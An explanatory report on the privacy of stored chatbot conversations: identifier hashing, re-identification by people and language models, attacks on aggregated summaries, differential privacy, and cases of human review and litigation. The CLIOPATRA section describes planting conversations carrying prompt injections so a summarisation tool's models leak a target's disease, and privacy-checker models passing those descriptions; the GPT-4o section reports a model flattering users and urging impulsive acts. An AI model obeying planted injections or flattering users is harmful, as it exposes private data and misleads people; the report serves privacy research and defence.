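The guesses relied partly on stereotypes. The model associated technical questions with men and classified nearly half of the women as men, and it didn't place anyone over 45 in the right age group. Portuguese made Brazilians easy to recognise. These characteristics don't identify anyone by themselves, but they narrow the search, as the vet's job does, and redaction leaves them in the text. A wrong guess can also harm the user if an advertiser or investigator acts on it.

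### Four kinds of identifier

An operator can replace an identifier such as customer_20418 in its logs with a code. The kind of code determines who can reverse it and how many log entries it links together. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same input always gives the same string, and there is no practical way to calculate the input from the string. A keyed hash also uses a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce the string.

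| Code in the log | What it links | Who can turn it back |
|---|---|---|
| Random code, new for each conversation | One conversation | Someone with the table that matches codes to customers |
| Plain hash of the customer's number | Everything the customer ever does | Anyone who can try all possible numbers |
| Keyed hash, always with the same key | Everything the customer ever does | Someone with the key |
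| Keyed hash with a new key each month | One month's activity | Someone with that month's key, and nobody once it is gone |

A plain hash offers almost no protection for short inputs. A ten-digit phone number has at most 10 billion possible values, so an attacker can hash all of them and compare the results with the hashes in the log. An ordinary laptop can compute ten million hashes per second, which means this takes about 17 minutes, and the resulting list works for every customer. A good graphics card would need only seconds. For five-digit customer numbers, the laptop would need a hundredth of a second. Adding the same extra text to every number before hashing doesn't help if the attacker knows the text.

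Plain hashes of IP addresses can also be reversed by trying every possible address. WildChat's public version includes a hashed IP address for each conversation. There are about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, so if the curators had used a plain hash, a laptop could try them all in about seven minutes.

With a keyed hash, the attacker also needs the key. A random 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to try. But an employee with the key can still hash every customer number and look for matches, so the insurer should keep the key away from the people who read the logs. The coded records remain personal data for the insurer.

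A keyed hash that never changes also links a customer's records as fully as the customer number did. Changing the key limits this. If someone wrote 427 prompts evenly over 18 months, a monthly key would divide them into groups of about 24. But analysts then can't tell whether a customer came back after three months, and the security team can't recognise an abuser who waits for the next key. The insurer also has to keep each old key for as long as it stores that month's records, or it can't find them when a customer asks for deletion. With a retention period of 30 days, it would need only the current key and the previous one.

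### AOL's numbered users

In the best-known failure of this kind, the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 people on 4 August 2006 for researchers to use. It had replaced account names with numbers, but each number linked all of one person's searches over three months, so people could be identified without reversing the numbers.

Within days of AOL releasing the search files, two reporters at The New York Times worked out that user 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, houses sold in a particular development and several people with the surname Arnold. She had also searched about numb fingers and a badly behaved dog. She confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL had taken the files down by then, but others had already copied them.

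Redaction could have removed the surname and perhaps the town. A new number for each session would have separated Arnold's searches for her relatives from those about her health, unless she made both in the same session.

Chat histories seem to be about as revealing as search histories. Zaman and Garimella obtained ChatGPT conversations, as well as searches and viewing records from Google and YouTube, for 212 people in India. The conversations gave the best guesses of age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income.

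### Language models as investigators

The reporters had to read the searches and phone people. Lermen and colleagues gave similar work to language models that could search the web, for $1 to $4 per person. They tested 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts. The models correctly named 226 of the users (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest. People who publish their LinkedIn page are probably easier to find than people who want to hide, so the rate for forum users in general is probably lower.

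To test larger groups, the researchers used a four-step process. One model extracts revealing details from each person's posts, a search finds the most similar profiles, a stronger model compares the best candidates, and a confidence score determines whether the system names anyone. The researchers searched 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the ones that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. They found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for a method based on the attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews in the 2000s.

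Changing the key may also protect stored text less than expected. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later profile, a year apart, and mixed the later profiles with those of other users. The attack matched the two profiles for a third of the users at 99% precision. The insurer's customers write less than these users, who had hundreds of comments each, but a new code doesn't hide that the person asking in April about a second round of IVF at Marlow Street is the one who asked in March about the first.

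### What carries over to chat logs

The closest evidence to a redacted chat log comes from an AI system's interviews with 125 scientists about their work, which Anthropic published after removing some details. An earlier study by Li tried to identify 24 of the scientists and named six. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 who had talked about their past research, and concluded that they had identified nine correctly and two incorrectly. They had to judge the matches by hand, so these numbers are uncertain. The nine are 7% of the 125 scientists, and were identified from one conversation each, without a user identifier.

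Scientists are easy to identify because their published papers describe the same projects they discuss. Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a debt haven't written about it anywhere else, so an outsider has less to match their questions against. Lermen and colleagues also cite a study in which even the best language models had trouble identifying people in anonymised court decisions.

Someone who already knows something about the user poses a greater risk. A manager who knows that an employee is 38 and was away in March might recognise the IVF conversation at once, and the insurer's own staff could compare it with claims. They could do this for a single conversation without a language model, but a model could make the same comparison across the whole log for a few dollars per person. A user identifier is therefore riskier next to stored text than next to token counts. The insurer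 can keep a monthly code with its usage records and give the stored conversations only random session codes, provided that the two sets don't share a session code or an exact time that could be used to link them.

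## Attacks on aggregated summaries, and summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Even a redacted conversation can be traced to its writer, so an operator may prefer to share only descriptions of groups of conversations, as Anthropic does with Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). But a language model writes those descriptions from the conversations, so private details can get into them by accident or through an attack. Researchers tested both possibilities in 2026. Google has instead used random noise to limit what a summary can reveal about any one conversation, which makes the summary less detailed.

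### Planting secrets to see whether they come out

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tests for accidental leaks. Mehta generated 3,000 one-message conversations on 24 topics and planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in about 60% of them. Software grouped the conversations by topic and described each group, and Mehta counted the planted strings that appeared word for word in the descriptions.

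In the first run, the descriptions quoted examples from their groups, and 50 of the 52 groups containing planted strings leaked at least one. Most conversations contained a planted string, so almost any quotation would include one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, because each description quoted very little.

In the second run, the software dropped groups of fewer than 25 conversations and masked anything that looked like a phone number, an email address or a planted string. Nothing leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The absence of leaks is less impressive because the filter already had the patterns of the planted strings, whereas an operator can't know in advance what all its customers' secrets look like. Mehta also counted only exact copies, so a description mentioning "a 38-year-old who had IVF in March" would not have counted as a leak. The benchmark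 is a good argument against quoting conversations in reports, but it is weak evidence about tools that paraphrase them, such as Anthropic Insights.

### An attacker who adds conversations

*CLIOPATRA*, accepted for NeurIPS 2026, describes an attack on Clio, a paraphrasing tool. Researchers from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google Research tested the attack on a local copy they built, not the live system. In each trial, they mixed 1,000 WildChat conversations with one invented medical conversation, the target, which gave a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease. The attacker knew the age, the gender and one symptom, and tried to identify the disease from a list of 47 possibilities.

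The attack exploits the tool's minimum group size. Suppose the tool drops any group of fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker submits 49 that resemble what the target probably wrote. If the tool puts the target's conversation in the same group, the group reaches 50 and its description appears in the results. Otherwise, the group has only 49 and the tool drops it. The planted conversations also contain instructions that cause the tool's language models to include medical details in the description, a technique called prompt injection. The attacker then searches the published descriptions for one that fits the target.

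The researchers repeated this for 100 targets with four model families. In the version below, the attacker answers only if a description contains an answer.

| Models running the tool | Targets for which the attacker named a disease | Correct answers among these |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| LLaMA | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

For comparison, a strong language model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed the disease correctly for 22% of all targets. The attacker using Claude answers for fewer than 22% of targets, but can tell which answers are reliable.

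The study's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, a model Anthropic's instructions weren't designed for. The 17% figure for Claude is closer to Anthropic's own tool, but it depends on an old model, Claude Haiku 3, which wrote the one-sentence summaries and left the disease in 49 of 100. This didn't clearly violate Anthropic's published instructions, which say to omit personal details and list names, locations and contact details as examples, but not illnesses.

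The researchers also tried the attack on 100 programming requests that each contained a secret access key, and recovered 56 of the keys. These requests told the assistant to reproduce the key unchanged, which real users rarely do, so the 56% probably overstates the risk to ordinary programmers.

### Larger samples and the automated check

Anthropic's runs are much larger than 1,000 conversations. When the researchers enlarged the collection, the planted conversations ended up in the target's group less often. The figures below are for Claude, with an attacker who knew five symptoms.

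| Conversations in the collection | Targets for which the attacker named a disease |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

All the answers were still correct. Two targets out of 100 are too few to estimate a precise rate, and each run in Anthropic's pilot was even larger, at about 250,000 conversations. The researchers consider exposing even a handful of people a serious breach, because a tool presented as private should protect everyone.

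In one respect the experiment was much easier than a real attack, because the target's conversation was always in the collection. Anthropic draws a random sample. If it sampled one conversation in 1,000, a given target would have a 0.1% chance of being included, and the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. The number included would also vary. If too many were included, the group would appear with or without the target, and the model might write the description from a selection that left the target out.

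The tool's last safeguard is a model that rates each description for privacy. The researchers gave it 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease. It rejected none and gave more than half of them the best possible rating. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't help. The checkers' stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names, that age and gender are common knowledge, and that the illnesses were generic. Those reasons are fair if the reader knows nothing about the target, but a checker has no information about what an attacker already knows.

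Human reviewers might not do much better. In another version of the attack, the planted conversations led the tool to write descriptions that looked like harmless requests. With Claude, the attacker still named the disease for 25% of targets, compared with 26% without the disguise.

### The audit of Anthropic's pilot

Before publishing the group data from its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic gave it to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which specialises in finding weaknesses from an attacker's perspective. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available on request. Anthropic also gave it a threat model, which describes the attackers and harms Anthropic wants to guard against.

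The threat model assumes a competent outsider who uses the best available AI models and any public source. This attacker knows how the tool works, including roughly what its prompts contain, and has everything published about the study. Anthropic counts four results as harms:

- linking a named person to their use of Claude or to something they discussed
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
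- learning something about the members of a small, recognisable group, such as one local congregation
- linking an organisation to activity it has not made public

An attack can succeed without singling anyone out. It might narrow a group to 20 real people, which would be more serious if they wanted to leave their partners than if they liked swimming. Anthropic also checks each release against the EDPB's three draft tests for anonymous data.

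A reader can sometimes work out a figure that the tool has suppressed. If 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the reader can infer that the remaining one shows high frustration. Anthropic considers this a problem only if it leads to one of the four harms.

The lab didn't re-identify any users or find any other violation of the threat model. It recognised a popular open-source project from one description, because the description repeated wording specific to that project. Nobody could connect the project with a particular user, so Anthropic left the description in the data. But Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, change the tool so that its descriptions repeat fewer distinctive phrases, and run the lab's linking method on future releases itself.

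This is useful evidence about the particular descriptions Anthropic published. But the lab received them after the tool had finished, so it could not plant conversations beforehand.

### The disagreement about planting

Anthropic considered planted conversations in its threat model and judged the attack possible, but the effort "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's sampling period only afterwards, so attackers would have to plant conversations without knowing when the sampling would happen or what the researchers would ask. The conversations would then have to be randomly sampled, end up in the right group, and get past automated and human review.

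The *CLIOPATRA* researchers had reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and described measures it was exploring. They don't accept that the audit rules the attack out. They reply that Anthropic now lets outside researchers in and publishes the results, which gives those researchers, or people they know, both a motive and the inside knowledge to plant conversations. An attacker would still have to plant enough conversations, possibly millions, but the *CLIOPATRA* researchers cite Anthropic's own September 2026 report on misuse as evidence that malicious actors already operate on that scale. They also argue that combining several filters doesn't produce a guarantee when none of the filters offers one.

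Anthropic's argument is strong for attacks by a stranger but weaker for attacks by someone involved in a study. Anthropic considers malicious researchers separately, and says that its staff review every study design, that researchers never see conversations, and that a trial on WildChat would expose a suspicious question. But a researcher with an innocent question could still tell a friend what to plant. Neither Anthropic's threat model nor the audit covers this combination.

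The disagreement also reflects the researchers' interests. Anthropic wants to expand the programme. Peter Kairouz of Google, one of the researchers, helped design the system that the study recommends, which has a mathematical guarantee. Damien Desfontaines, a consultant on such guarantees, takes a middle position on his blog, Ted is writing things. He thinks that Clio may not need a guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly, but that companies should explain why they don't use one. He wrote this before the pilot's data became public, so that reason no longer holds.

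An experiment could settle whether the attack is practical. Anthropic would create accounts for invented people and have them hold conversations containing known secrets. An outside team with a fixed budget and only the knowledge a research partner would have would plant conversations through ordinary accounts. Anthropic would then run the current tool at full scale, with reviewers who had not been told about the test, and the team would try to recover the secrets. The experiment would measure how much more often the team is right with the published descriptions than without them.

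Random sampling would leave out most of the invented people, so the experiment should place them in the sample on purpose. Anthropic could account for sampling afterwards by multiplying the success rate by the chance that a real target is included. If the team failed on all 300 targets, that attack's success rate would probably be below 1%. But no number of failures could rule out a better attack, so an experiment can't provide the guarantee the researchers want.

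### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy does provide a guarantee, by limiting how much any one record can affect what an operator publishes. Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A procedure M that includes some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

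A smaller ε (epsilon) means the results are more alike with and without the conversation. The second number, δ (delta), allows for a tiny chance of exceeding the limit and is zero in the simplest procedures.

One such procedure adds a random whole number, called noise, to a count. Suppose 640 of the insurer's conversations this month were about fertility treatment, including the one about a second round of IVF. Without that conversation, the count would be 639. The probability of adding noise x, which may be negative, is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). If ε is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), each step away from zero halves the probability. The noise is then 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on.

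| Published count | Probability with the IVF conversation (640) | Probability without it (639) |
|---|---|---|
| 638 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 639 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 640 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 641 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

In every row, one probability is exactly twice the other, so the published count can at most double or halve the odds that the conversation is included. A manager who initially put the chance at 10% could raise that estimate to 18% at most. The limit holds even if the manager knows all 639 other conversations.

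The guarantee also holds if an attacker wrote the other conversations. Suppose the tool adds this noise to the size of each group before comparing it with the minimum of 50. A group of 49 planted conversations then appears with probability 1/3, or 2/3 if the target's conversation is added. If the group appears, the attacker can no longer be sure that the target's conversation is in it.

The average error is about 1.3, whether the true count is 640 or 3, so noise matters much less for large groups. If the operator fixes its categories in advance, noise can replace the minimum group size. The insurer could then see roughly how many of the 640 answers about fertility treatment were wrong, a figure that the minimum suppressed in the earlier example. The reported count might be 9 or 12 instead of 10, which is close enough for the insurer to notice the problem.

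*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes two rules that make larger systems possible. Anything computed only from protected results is protected to the same degree. When several results use the same conversations, their ε values add up. If the insurer published its count 100 times with fresh noise each time, readers could average the noise away, and the total ε would be 69, which is too high to give meaningful protection.

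The next table shows what different values of ε mean, ignoring δ. Google has used all four in the work described below.

| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can change | A belief of 1% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.04% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 17 | 24 million | over 99.99% |

These are worst cases, and a particular attack may reveal much less. But a guarantee with an ε of 17 isn't enough on its own to show that a system is safe.

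### From noisy counts to written descriptions

Adding noise to a sentence is harder than adding it to a number. To avoid this problem, the system Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built at Google and describe in *Urania* has the language model write from noisy keyword counts instead of from conversations.

1. A model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into an embedding, as in Anthropic's tool.
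2. A noisy version of k-means groups the conversations.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips those that then fall below a minimum.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
5. A model writes a title and description from those keywords alone.

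The fourth step needs five times as much noise as a single count would, because one conversation can affect five keywords. The keyword list must not reveal anything either, so the system builds it from public conversations or adds separate noise when building it.

Knop and Liu write that this makes it impossible for the model to reveal sensitive data through prompt injection. The final model never reads what an attacker wrote, but "impossible" is too strong when ε is large. In *CLIOPATRA*, the researchers attacked a version of the system that used the list of diseases as its keywords, the worst case for privacy. At an ε of 25, 15% to 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the model family, compared with 100% against Clio. At an ε of 50, 58% to 100% were correct.

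The designers' own leakage test is less informative about the protection because the attack barely worked even on the unprotected version, a simplified Clio. Liu and colleagues ran their system and the simplified Clio on up to 100 invented conversations. They included a sensitive conversation in half of the runs and tried to identify those runs from the descriptions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against their system and 0.58 against the simplified Clio.

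### How much detail survives

Liu and colleagues ran their system and the simplified Clio on a large public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured lost detail by checking how many of the topics found by the simplified Clio also appeared in their system's output. The ε totals below are sums of the values they report for each step.

| Total ε | Topics that survived |
|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% |
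| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strictest. Much of the loss came from the noisy grouping, which found fewer centres and put some of them where there were no conversations.

The descriptions also became vaguer. One user had asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio described the group as "Russian Language Support and Communication", while the protected system described it as "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The word "Russian" may not have been on the keyword list.

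Language models acting as judges nevertheless preferred the protected descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds of description averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

More data allows much stronger protection. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, applied the system to 2.1 million conversations in which people had used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and still obtained about 800 groups, some as specific as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". They could report that nearly 80% of the conversations about social media trends involved pictures of people, but there was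 too much noise to compare precisely how wordy the prompts were in different categories. The insurer's 100,000 conversations a month would support far fewer groups at the same ε.

An operator that knows its questions in advance can keep more detail with a different design. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of questions, identifies the categories needed to answer them, and releases an artificial table whose rows describe invented conversations. Noise protects the statistics that the table reproduces, including how often two categories occur together. On WildChat, a language model answered 53% to 63% of factual questions correctly using only the table, compared with 6% to 7% using the descriptions from Liu and colleagues' system.

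The comparison favours SHIP because it was built to answer set questions, while the older system is meant for exploring unknown data. Surprisingly, SHIP did best at the strictest setting tested, an ε of 1, so noise was probably not its main limitation. It did badly at reproducing the order of topics in long conversations, because most long sequences are too rare to be kept. The insurer could therefore use it to learn which topics go with wrong answers, but not to follow how a conversation went wrong over ten turns.

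### Keeping the text away from the operator

The systems described so far add noise to what an operator releases, but the operator still has the conversations. Google's "provably private insights" are meant to prevent even its own staff from reading those conversations. Google first used the method in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech, to learn what people record. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that the method uses transcripts only from people who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone".

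The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. On Google's servers, a key service releases the decryption key only to those programs. Both the service and the programs run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and can prove which software it is running. One program uses a small language model to sort the transcript into a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting", and another counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise to the counts. Google's analysts receive only the noisy totals. The code is open source and a public log lists the approved versions, so outsiders can check what the programs do.

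Analysts can change the model's question at any time. Even a question designed to pick out one person would produce only a noisy count. A summary written by the model would need the much stricter handling described above.

The noise can hide an upload only if the upload's effect is limited, and choosing the limit can cause a leak. Google bases the limit on the 83rd percentile of what uploads contribute. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) show in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that an attacker could surround one person's upload with 99 fake ones, arranged so that this person's value is the 83rd percentile, and then read the value from the limit. The system therefore also adds noise when it chooses the limit. They also warn that fake uploads can defeat a minimum group size, which supports the argument in *CLIOPATRA*, although Kairouz worked on both.

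The lengths of encrypted messages, the timing of programs and their patterns of memory use could still reveal information. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the hardware maker is not working with the operator. Outsiders can't verify that Google deletes uploads on time.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The most important fact about any value of ε is what it protects, which in Liu and colleagues' system and the Gemini study is one conversation, not one person. If a person has several conversations in the data, their values add up. A person with 75 conversations, the median in the donated ChatGPT histories described earlier, would have a total of 3 in the Gemini study, which allows the odds to change by a factor of up to 20. At an ε of 1 per conversation, the total would be 75 and the limit would be meaningless.

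Google's descriptions of Recorder differ on whether the privacy guarantee applies to each user or each upload. Lagzdin and Ramage give an ε of 1 per user, as do slides from a June 2026 talk published by USENIX, whereas Cheu and colleagues count each upload separately. These descriptions agree only if each user contributes a single upload to an analysis. The difference could matter legally, because the EDPB's draft check for inferences removes everything about a person, not just one conversation.

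Differential privacy doesn't make the results correct either. If the model puts half the complaints in the wrong category, the noisy totals will be wrong too. An attacker who plants 10,000 conversations about fertility treatment can't find out whether a particular customer asked about it, but can make the insurer believe that 10,640 customers did.

Adding noise to the published results also doesn't protect the original log. Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't address the risks of collecting conversations centrally and having outside companies process them. The insurer could publish only noisy counts and still have the whole IVF conversation on its servers, where an employee or a thief could read it.

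## Cases in which stored conversations were used, demanded or exposed

In the cases below, the people who read stored conversations include safety staff, contractors, opposing lawyers and strangers using search engines. Some of these readers probably prevented harm. Most of the cases concern ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users and has attracted many lawsuits, so they are a better guide to consumer chatbots than to an insurer's assistant.

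### A threat reported to the FBI

A ChatGPT user in Palm Beach County, Florida, repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and OpenAI contacted the FBI. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Washington Post, gives the details from a police affidavit. The FBI alerted officers in Florida, who identified the woman and found that he had sent her anonymous messages after their break-up. They arrested him in May 2026, and he faced charges of stalking and making electronic threats. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years of probation.

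OpenAI uses software to find conversations like these, and staff can then read them. The company may contact the police if the reviewers see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Police said the text supported the credibility of the threats, which token counts could not have done.

The case is weaker evidence for keeping everyone's conversations for a long time. Software can flag a threat on the day someone types it, and the operator can then keep that conversation and delete the rest. The reviewers may have needed several of this man's conversations to see that he kept returning to the subject, but TechSpot doesn't report how far apart those conversations were.

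OpenAI hasn't said how often it reports users to the police, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless conversations its staff read for each real threat they find. It does publish the number of accounts whose data it discloses in response to government requests. It disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

### Millions of banned accounts

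Enforcement against misuse is much more common than referral to the police. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals in the same period and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026).

These figures give only a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans the wrong people. Overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans, which would be the error rate if everyone wrongly banned had appealed and won. They are also 10.6% of appeals, and if the same share of all bans were mistaken, about 1.2 million accounts would be affected. The true number is probably in between, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal, while some wrongly banned users switch to another chatbot instead of appealing.

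The total number of banned accounts also doesn't show how useful stored conversations are. Anthropic bans accounts for what people type, but also for breaking its terms of service and for use from unsupported countries, and it doesn't publish a breakdown by reason. An operator could detect some of these violations from metadata such as location.

Anthropic sent 15,079 child safety reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. About 84% came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The check can run when the file arrives, without an archive of conversations. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that looks for previously unknown images. Only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking, imminent risk to a minor and similar matters, which are more likely to require someone to read the conversation.

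### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Real use can also reveal a model's faults, though sometimes only after the model has reached all users. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI completed the release the next day, a Friday, and monitored early use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

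In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes the evidence it had before the release.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A trial with a small number of users, judged by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the update |
| Conversations between the model and expert testers | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
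| A test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The ratings were a particularly poor check on this update because OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train it. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, even if its answers are bad for people. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy under control, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse.

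The pre-release trial conversations presumably contained sycophantic replies, but nobody had set up a test to look for them. A grader for sycophancy could have compared the new model's replies with the old model's on a few thousand conversations. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Such a grader might not have been enough, since OpenAI's later replay experiments did not detect a threefold rise in replies that encouraged emotional reliance, a closely related fault.

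It is also unclear what exposed the fault after release. OpenAI credits early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but doesn't say whether anyone read stored conversations. One of OpenAI's main lessons was that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Aggregated summaries could have shown that change without anyone reading individual conversations.

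### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The article, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts.

The contractors try to improve the quality of ChatGPT's answers. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarises Cox's findings, they check whether a reply answers the question and look for condescension, emojis, sycophancy and stock AI phrases. ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but not that it enjoys something "as a chef". One reviewer complained that the rules keep changing and often conflict. The work pays more than $50 an hour. Separate teams look for threats of violence and self-harm.

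The contractors don't see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. This partly defeats the purpose of removing the username, because it links the conversation to facts from earlier ones. If the person asking about a second round of IVF had once mentioned a town and a job to ChatGPT, a contractor might see all three together.

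OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before the contractors see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin identifies the software as Privacy Filter. Tech Times UK says details are especially likely to get through in shorter sessions, which is consistent with the filter's known weakness on text that gives it little context.

The main dispute is whether users knew that people might read their chats. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. 404 Media also asked OpenAI where it tells users that this may happen. Constantin reports that OpenAI didn't answer at first, but pointed to a help page after the story appeared.

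OpenAI's help page on consumer data gives four reasons why authorised staff and outside service providers may read conversations: to investigate abuse or security incidents, to provide support and fix problems, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. A June 2026 copy of the page, *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, contains the same passage, so OpenAI had disclosed human review at least three months before the story. It is doubtful that a passage on a help page made most users aware of it. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB* to argue that OpenAI had to tell users about the contractors from the start. That ruling settles who has the duty under European law, but not whether a help page is enough to fulfil it.

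Opting out of model improvement prevents only the last of the four uses. Deleting a conversation doesn't always help either, because OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion doesn't cover chats that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account. OpenAI could therefore still have a conversation it prepared for review in this way after the user has deleted it.

Other companies also pay people to read chats. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does this only for users who have turned on the setting, and removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini carries a notice that people review some saved chats.

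*AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports more serious exposure. Contractors said they repeatedly saw personal data such as phone numbers and email addresses in conversations with Meta's chatbot, and two said they saw selfies. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it intentionally limits what personal information contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may see some as part of their work, in line with its privacy policies.

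These reports show that contractors could see private details and that the companies' filters didn't remove all of them. None of the reports describes a reviewer who recognised or harmed a user.

### Lawsuits over who sees the chats

Two days after the Project Lily story, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. They allege that outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent and that the company therefore misled them about privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. News outlets had reported no ruling in the case by early December 2026.

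OpenAI may defend itself as it has in an older suit. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) describes a complaint that a San Diego user filed on 13 May 2026. She alleges that tracking code in ChatGPT sent users' queries and personal identifiers to Meta and Google in real time, breaching federal wiretap law and other laws. In August, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues in the filing, quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), that she agreed to terms which "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties.

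If the court accepts that argument, a general clause in the terms of use could also protect OpenAI in the suit over human review. The facts alleged in San Diego, by contrast, concern copies sent elsewhere while people were using ChatGPT, so a short retention period at OpenAI would have made no difference.

A third proposed class action, filed on 13 October, alleges that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. A child's agreement to a privacy policy may not count as consent, so the defence OpenAI used in San Diego could be weaker here.

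### The New York Times and the deleted chats

A lawsuit can also force an operator to keep conversations that it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a combined action covering 16 lawsuits (National Law Review, 2026). The publishers want to know how ChatGPT has used their articles in its answers, and they argued that OpenAI was destroying evidence whenever it deleted a chat.

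| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Magistrate Judge Ona Wang orders OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete |
| 26 September 2025 | The general duty to keep newly deleted chats ends |
| November 2025 | OpenAI contests an order to hand over 20 million conversations |
| 5 January 2026 | District Judge Sidney Stein upholds Wang's orders |
| 9 March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs |

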